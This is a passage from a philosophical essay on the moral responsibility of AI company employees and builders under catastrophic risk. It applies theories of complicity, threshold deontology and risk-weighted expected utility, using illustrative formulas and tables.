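This is a weak objection to an engineer who resigns. A factory owner who gives people cancer violates their rights, but a chemist who gives up cancer research doesn't violate the rights of the patients he might have cured. The objection is stronger against a government that bans AI, because a ban stops other people from helping, like a guard who keeps a surgeon out of the operating theatre. Supporters of a ban have to justify it to the people who will die waiting for that help. They can say that a later government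 can lift a ban but nobody can undo extinction, though lifting it in 30 years would probably be too late for people who are already old.

### Complicity

Even if the industry wrongs everyone by endangering them without consent, an engineer whose employer could easily replace her may say that she has hardly done anything herself. The philosopher Christopher Kutz rejects this defence. So many crews took part in the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945 that no single one made much difference, but Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, holds every participant accountable for the whole raid. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about his work, imagines an airman who says he doesn't care what happened because he had no effect on the number of people killed. Most of us would think something was wrong with him.

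Kutz holds that people are accountable for what their group does if they intentionally take part in it, regardless of how much difference they make. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) discusses two of his examples. In one, an engineer designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company also puts them in landmines. In the other, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, does research for the US Defense Department in a university laboratory and says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that Miriam's work makes sense only as part of the department's larger project, so at some level she must intend to contribute to it.

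Pauer-Studer doubts that this says enough about people who deceive themselves so well that they see no conflict. She looks instead at what the job requires. A basketball player may commit a foul, but he can't reject the rules and still be a basketball player. Similarly, an employee can't coherently disown her organisation's aims if her professional role depends on them. By this test, a pretraining researcher can't say that she has nothing to do with making AI more powerful, because that is her job. A safety researcher has a better case if her employer lets her work against the danger even when it slows the company down.

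In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. People who commit the wrong together, such as a robbery gang and its getaway driver, are co-principals who each bear full responsibility.

Suppose the wrong is building dangerously powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it. A pretraining researcher who adopts her company's plan and trains the model is a co-principal. A safety researcher and an office manager at the same company are probably accomplices. For accomplices, Lepora and Goodin have a formula, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives as

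blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S).

R stands for how freely and knowingly a person acts, B for how bad the wrong is, C for how much she contributes to it, and S for how much she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. C is higher if the wrong couldn't happen without her, if she is close to it in the chain of events, or if nobody can undo what she did. The table uses invented scores from 0 to 1.

| Accomplice | R | B | C | S | Blame |
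|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher who wants the company to slow down | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Safety researcher who wants it to win the race | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Office manager who just needs a job | 0.8 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Office manager who believes in the race | 0.8 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.52 |

Under the formula, a reluctant pretraining researcher can be slightly less to blame than the enthusiastic office manager. If she doesn't share the company's purpose at all and only goes along with its plan, she counts as an accomplice, and with a contribution of 0.5 her blame is 0.50. Few people would agree with that ranking, which suggests that the formula gives too much weight to what people hope for and too little to what they do.

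Being complicit is not always wrong. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of their book, explains that for them an accomplice "has a case to answer" but may have a good answer. Oskar Schindler did business with the Nazis and contributed to their war effort, but he also saved more than a thousand Jews. Lepora and Goodin still want people to admit that a lesser evil is an evil, and not to excuse themselves by pointing to their pure intentions. A safety researcher has a good answer if her research lowers the risk by much more than her presence at the company raises it. The office manager can't give that answer, though she has much less to answer for.

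### When enough is at stake

Most people who believe in rights think a large enough disaster can override them. Smith notes that even Nozick, one of the strictest defenders of rights, allowed that it might be permissible to infringe them to avert "catastrophic moral horror". This view is called threshold deontology. Deontology holds that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, and the threshold is the amount of good needed to make such an act permissible.

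In a simple version, a person may endanger others without their consent only if she does at least K times as much good as harm. The acceptable-risk threshold for building advanced AI becomes B / (B + KL), and the break-even probability for an engineer who brings the launch forward becomes h / (h + Kr). The table applies these formulas to earlier examples, assuming that each year of waiting cuts the risk by 10%.

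| How heavily harm counts | Now or never, 1,360 extra years each | Now or never, 20 extra years each | Launching slightly sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally with good (K = 1) | 97% | 33% | 7% |
| 10 times as heavily | 77% | 5% | 0.75% |
| 100 times as heavily | 25% | 0.5% | 0.08% |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% and counts harm K times as heavily as good, with K set at 100, could still approve of building AI if the only alternative were to give up centuries of life for everyone. But she couldn't approve of hurrying it even at a risk of 1%. Critics object that any value of K is arbitrary, since nothing special happens between 99 and 100. Defenders can reply that the boundary is vague, like the one between careful and reckless driving, but that there are clear cases on both sides.

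A high risk of catastrophe makes the builder more blameworthy, because she exposes everyone to a greater danger. But it can also excuse an insider who does something she would normally consider wrong, such as working for a reckless company, if that is how she can reduce the danger. Suppose a safety researcher's presence adds one microdoom and her research averts 30. She passes the test if K is 10 but fails it if K is 100. A high p(doom) alone does not excuse her, because the excuse depends on how much of the risk she can remove.

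The builder can claim the same excuse. If the risk would rise from 20% to 40% if Anthropic stopped, then Anthropic prevents 1.6 billion expected deaths by continuing, and few people would insist on a moral rule if following it led to that many expected deaths. But an equally confident rival could make the same argument, and so could someone who wanted to sabotage both companies. People who break a moral rule because of an emergency therefore need good evidence that breaking it will help and that nothing less harmful would. Their excuse is also weaker if they helped to cause the emergency, as AI companies did by joining the race. A safety researcher is in a better position than a builder because she can reduce the danger without creating it.

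### Fear of the worst outcome

Some people reject expected value because they want to give bad outcomes extra weight, whoever suffers them. Hansson explains why expected value works well for decisions like seat-belt laws. If compulsory belts reduce the expected number of deaths from 400 to 300 a year, about 100 fewer people will die each year, because random variation averages out over so many accidents. It can't average out for extinction, which can happen to humanity only once.

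The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility, a theory for cautious people. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person's weights are lower than the probabilities, and might, for instance, be their squares.

*Choosing a future for humanity*, a blog post from Cardiff University, illustrates this kind of caution with two bird reserves. A birdwatcher is certain to see 10 new species at one. At the other, she has a 60% chance of seeing 20 and a 40% chance of seeing none, which averages 12. If she squares the 60% probability, the second reserve is worth 0.36 × 20, or 7.2, so she chooses the first.

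With squared weights, Bostrom's go/no-go threshold falls from 97% to 83%, because (1 − x)² × 1,400 must be greater than 40. If AI adds only 20 years to each life, the threshold falls from 33% to 18%. Even with this caution, someone with a p(doom) of 10% could approve of building AI in both cases.

Caution doesn't necessarily affect the decision to hurry. Someone who hopes to live for centuries can miss the chance by dying before the launch or because of it. However cautious she is, she wants the best chance of avoiding both, so her break-even risk is still 7%. But someone who is cautious on behalf of humanity will think it much worse for everyone to die at once than for a few people to die while waiting. With squared weights, her break-even risk is about 3.6%. Buchak thinks people should lean towards caution when they choose for others, and AI developers are choosing for others.

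Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that theories like Buchak's can favour extinction over survival, because some possible futures are worse than extinction. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 70% chance of a trillion happy lives and a 30% chance of a trillion miserable ones. If the happy future counts as 1, the miserable one as −1 and painless extinction as 0, survival has an expected value of 0.4. With squared weights, though, survival is worth −1 + 0.7² × 2, or −0.02, so a sufficiently cautious person would prefer extinction.

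Pettigrew expects many readers to take this as proof that people shouldn't judge actions by results alone, or that the argument values future lives in the wrong way. He doesn't take a side. The example also makes it harder to use caution as an argument against AI. People who fear extinction most will want to delay AI, but those who fear a miserable future more than extinction may not want humanity to survive.

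One reply in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* is that our choices affect which people will exist and how they will feel about risk, so we can't simply defer to future people's caution. Another is that even very cautious people might do better to work against dangers that could make the future miserable than to hasten humanity's end. Anyone who believes in rights can add that nobody may kill 8 billion people to spare their descendants a bad life.
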